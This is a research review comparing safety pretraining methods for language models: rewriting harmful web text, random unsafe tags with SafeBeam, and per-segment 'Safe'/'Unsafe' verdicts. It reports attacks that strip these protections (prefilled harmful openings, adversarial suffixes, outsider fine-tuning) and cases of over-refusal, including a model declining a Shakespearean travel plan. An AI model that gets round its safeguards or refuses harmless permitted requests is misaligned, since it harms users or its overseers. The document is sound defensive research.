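These comparisons overstate what a developer who already uses masks would gain, because the original continuations included openly harmful text that a mask would have removed from the loss. The safety judge also evaluated each continuation without the passage before it, so it would probably pass the remark about the brother. The rewriter might also leave the remark in, since the same kind of judgement guided its training.

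### Rewriting the passage itself

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) rewrite the harmful passage too. They score web text from 0 (safe) to 5. A language model rewrites text scored 1 to 3 in an educational style. For example, a page of lynching postcards became a conversation in which a parent explains racism to a child. Text scored 4 or 5 becomes articles about why harmful requests are wrong and dialogues in which someone refuses them.

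They pretrained 1.7-billion-parameter models on different versions of the data and gave every model the same safety fine-tuning. Then they fine-tuned each one on school mathematics, which is harmless but tends to weaken earlier safety training, and measured how often the models complied with harmful requests.

| Pretraining data | Compliance with harmful requests |
|---|---|
| Unchanged web text | 38.8% |
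| Only text scored 0 | 43.8% |
| Text scored 0 and rewritten text | 33.6% |
| The same, with refusal dialogues | 25.1% |
| The same, with moral education articles | 23.0% |

Training only on safe text made the models slightly worse. Maini and colleagues think this is because a model that never sees harmful material doesn't learn how to respond to it. If so, examples of good responses help more than clean data does, which would be a reason to try adding them after masked passages.

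But a rewritten document no longer contains the original abuse, so a model trained on it learns only from the polite version, and a user may still paste in abusive text. Tan and colleagues give this as their reason for leaving the unsafe passage unchanged and rewriting only what follows. The refusal dialogues do keep a harmful request in the context, but a request for help with fraud is rather different from an insult in a discussion thread.

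### Why the position of a tag matters

Maini and colleagues also added a special token, meaning "potentially unsafe content", to unsafe text. They inserted it before each word after the first with a 5% chance. Sam and colleagues, who later used the same data, explain that the model predicts these tokens as ordinary text, with no change to the loss.

Placing the tag at random teaches the model to detect unsafe text but not to stop writing it. At any point in unsafe text, the next token is a tag about 5% of the time, so a well-trained model gives the tag a probability of about 5% there and almost zero in safe text. In the training data, the rest of the unsafe passage usually follows the tag. A short insult may not get a tag at all. An 11-word insult has ten places for one, and the chance that at least one appears is only 40%.

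A tag can also come before or after the unsafe part of a segment. A tag before it can affect how the model reads the words that follow, much as the input flag did in the experiments with wrong tokens. Only a tag after it can be a judgement on what the model has just read or written.

Maini and colleagues used the 5% signal in a text generation procedure called SafeBeam. It keeps several candidate texts and at each step checks how likely the tag is to be the next token in each one. It then drops the half with the highest tag probability and continues the most probable of the rest. SafeBeam reduced compliance from 23.0% to 8.3%, but anyone who runs the model with an ordinary sampler loses that part of the protection.

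### A verdict after every segment

Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Safe Data*, put the judgement in a fixed place and make it end the text. Their method, Safety Reflection Pretraining, works as follows:

1. They split each document into segments of up to about 100 words, at sentence boundaries where possible.
2. A small classifier, Qwen3Guard-Gen-0.6B, labels each segment.
3. They insert the label after the segment as a short verdict, either "Safe" or "Unsafe" with a category such as "Violent".
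4. After an unsafe verdict, they add the end-of-text token, which makes a model stop generating.
5. They join everything up again in the original order.

In fine-tuning, they add verdicts to the assistant's answers in the same way, and begin each answer with a verdict on the user's prompt.

The café thread has only 42 words, so it would be a single segment, with the verdict and the end-of-text token after its last sentence.

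The model would also train on the whole thread. Li and colleagues describe no loss mask in pretraining, so the unsafe segments are ordinary targets (in fine-tuning, they mask only the user's prompt). The text after an unsafe segment also stays in the training data, after the end-of-text token. The method therefore teaches a model to notice harmful text and stop, but also to write that text.

A combination with masking would be easy to build. For a harmless opening $a$ and a masked span $h$, the loss would be

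$$-\log p(a) \;-\; \log p(\text{Unsafe, end of text} \mid a, h)$$

and the developer would drop the rest of the thread or start it again as a new document. Nothing in this loss rewards the model for writing the insult or for agreeing with it. The verdict also trains recognition directly, which could make up for the replies the model no longer learns from. Masking doesn't seem to get in the way of learning to stop, at least in medicine, where Rathi and Radford's masked model learned to refuse with a single token about as well as an unfiltered one.

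### What the verdicts achieved

Li and colleagues pretrained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens of educational web pages. They tried adding verdicts during pretraining, during fine-tuning, and during both. In their hardest test that involved no retraining, they wrote the first 20 characters of a harmful answer and let the model continue.

| Where the verdicts appeared | Harmful answers after a harmful opening |
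|---|---|
| Nowhere | 64% |
| Pretraining only | 65% |
| Fine-tuning only | 18% |
| Both | 7% |

Most of the improvement came from fine-tuning, but adding verdicts in pretraining more than halved the remaining failures. It also raised the share of unsafe responses the model detected from 80% to 91%, with slightly more false alarms.

Frequent verdicts worked better than rare ones. In smaller models, 21% of answers on this test were harmful with a verdict every 100 words, compared with 27% for every 200 words, 39% for every 300 and 33% for every 1,000. This agrees with Decoupled Refusal Training, where writing "sorry" at every position helped.

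This is a good test of learned continuation in that harmful text is already in the context. But that text is the start of the model's own answer, not an insult that a user has pasted. The training pages had also already been filtered for quality and safety, so they must have contained far less abuse than a forum, and the models mostly practised writing "Safe".

### Harmful answers that no document contained

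Li and colleagues built MedSafetyWorld, an artificial world of thousands of invented drugs and their effects, to test whether a model trained on safe data can become harmful. Documents in this world may say that a drug causes heart failure, since a patient might need to know about side effects. But answering "what causes heart failure?" with the name of a drug counts as harmful, because it tells someone how to hurt a person.

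They trained models with 135 million parameters on about 2.5 billion tokens of such text and taught them to refuse the harmful questions. They then tested the models in two ways, by writing the start of an answer for them to continue and by fine-tuning them on harmless questions.

| Treatment of harmful statements | Harmful answers after a prefilled opening | Harmful answers after harmless fine-tuning |
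|---|---|---|
| Filtered out | 30.6% | 43.2% |
| Rewritten as warnings | 43.0% | 62.0% |
| Filtered out, with verdicts added | 7.6% | 2.2% |

The filtered model was never trained on the statement that heart failure can come from a certain drug, but it could infer this from the statement that the drug causes heart failure. Filtering out every mention of a dangerous effect almost completely stopped such inferences, but it also cut accuracy on permitted questions from 73% to 54%. The model with verdicts scored 75% on those questions.

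A loss mask has the same weakness as the filter here, since a model can often reconstruct text it was never trained to write. The result is therefore a good argument for adding a stop signal to a developer's other measures. It is weaker evidence about learned continuation, because the model with verdicts was trained on the filtered data, which contained no harmful statements followed by verdicts.

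### When to start

Sam and colleagues trained models on 600 billion tokens and varied when they introduced the rewritten text, refusals and tags from *Safety Pretraining*. They introduced this data at the start, after 20% of training, after 60% or never, and used only safe text before it.

With ordinary sampling, introducing the new data after 20% or 60% of pretraining made the models safest, both before and after instruction tuning. After further fine-tuning on mathematics, the models that started on the data at 20% were safest. With SafeBeam, it was generally better to include the data from the beginning of pretraining, presumably because the model needs a lot of training to predict the tag reliably. But against an attack that adds an optimised string of nonsense to the prompt, SafeBeam worked much better when the data was introduced at 20% or 60%.

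The design can't fully separate the effects of timing and quantity, because a model that starts training on the new data later also sees less of it. But seeing more of the new data did not consistently make the models safer, so quantity alone doesn't explain the results.

This is consistent with Rathi and Radford's finding that a mask works far better when applied from the first step, because the delayed models had no harmful text to learn from in the early phase. A developer could mask harmful passages throughout training and add the stop signals after the first fifth.

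### The classifier's mistakes become lessons

When the classifier misses a harmful reply, a loss mask leaves the reply in the loss, so the model trains on it. A method with verdicts also adds "Safe" after the reply. If the classifier doesn't flag "Exactly, and his brother is just the same" as a reply to an insult, the model learns to endorse the remark as well as to write it. Using 100-word segments reduces the problem because an insult and its reply often fall in the same segment, but a long thread will separate some of them.

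False alarms matter too, because most text is harmless. On a set of safety benchmarks, Qwen3Guard flagged 91.3% of unsafe responses and 3.6% of safe ones. If 1% of the segments in a corpus were unsafe and these rates held, about four out of five end-of-text tokens added after flagged segments would follow harmless text. The real proportion is probably much lower, because benchmarks contain many borderline cases, but a developer should measure it before training on the verdicts.

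### Unnatural endings

People on a forum keep replying after someone is rude. A model trained on threads cut off at the rude post learns less about how people calm an argument down or defend someone, which a moderator might want it to know. Adding a written objection after the rude post avoids this, but creates another problem if one language model writes all the objections in the same voice.

Some evidence suggests that training on artificial continuations can make a model worse. *Backtracking for Safety* (2025) describes a method that teaches a model to replace only the harmful part of an answer, again without training it to write that part. When *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* tested that method's recipe for generating training data, the resulting model answered ordinary chat prompts much worse than a standard one. One suggested reason is that safe continuations written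 by a single model may be unlike what the model being trained would write.

Pretraining with verdicts did not have this effect. Li and colleagues' model scored 46.8 on general benchmarks with verdicts and 47.6 without them. Short labels between paragraphs evidently harm general performance less than rewritten paragraphs do, or at least no more.

### Stopping when the user needs an answer

A model that has learned to stop after hostile text may fail users who want an answer about that text, such as a moderator who pastes in an insult or a historian with a page of propaganda.

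Decoupled Refusal Training raised the share of harmless but alarming-sounding questions that the model refused, such as how to kill a Python program, from 18.8% to 64.0%. Adding 200 such questions with proper answers to the training data lowered it to 18.0%, and the average success rate of attacks rose only from 8.8% to 13.2%. However, the added questions came from the same collection as the test questions, so the fix may not extend to quoted abuse.

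Results conflict on how the pretraining methods affect helpfulness. Maini and colleagues found that their model was more helpful than a standard one on questions that only sound harmful. Li and colleagues found that the same model was less helpful than their own baseline on everyday requests, with 88.7% helpful answers against 93.7%. It declined to write a travel plan for Japan in Shakespearean style because this would not be "culturally appropriate". Li and colleagues' model with verdicts was the most helpful, at 96.0%.

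None of these tests involves discussing an abusive comment. A sensible approach would be to train the model to end its answer after "Unsafe" only when it is writing the harmful text itself. If the harmful text is in the user's message, the model would write "Unsafe" and then go on to what the user asked for. The developer would include plenty of examples of both cases in the training data.

### A habit that later training can erase

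Li and colleagues found that a model pretrained with verdicts and then given ordinary fine-tuning produced harmful answers 65% of the time, no better than a model pretrained without them. Before any fine-tuning, the model pretrained with verdicts had completed harmful texts only 2.9% of the time, compared with 9.9% for the baseline. Ordinary instruction tuning was enough to eliminate this advantage.

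If both training stages include verdicts, the model keeps the habit through further training as long as the developer controls how the model is fine-tuned and run. Li and colleagues assume that customers can fine-tune the model only through the developer's service. The developer mixes about 30 of the original fine-tuning examples into each customer's data and starts every answer with the token that opens a verdict. Without these two measures, for example when anyone can download the model, the protection mostly disappears.

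| Further fine-tuning | Harmful answers, developer in control | Harmful answers, outsider in control |
|---|---|---|
| On school mathematics | 0% | 20.75% |
| On harmful answers | 7% | 79.5% |

Adding a short hint about the next segment to each verdict didn't help. After fine-tuning on mathematics without the two safeguards, that version gave harmful answers 33.5% of the time.

Starting in pretraining seems to make the habit more durable. When outsiders' data was harmful but the developer kept control, verdicts learned only in fine-tuning soon disappeared, while those learned in both stages lasted. Maini and colleagues report a similar result for tags. After mathematics training, compliance was about 8% if the tags were in the pretraining data and about 30% if they were only in the fine-tuning data. The 8% matches the result for their full method, so the rewritten text may be partly responsible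 for the low figure.

Safety Reflection Pretraining trains on the unsafe segments, so a model that stops writing verdicts still retains what it learned from those segments. If the developer had masked them and cut off the replies, an outsider would have less to uncover. That is probably the best reason to try combining masking and cut-off replies with Safety Reflection Pretraining, and the experiment would need little more than a change to the loss in Li and colleagues' existing method.
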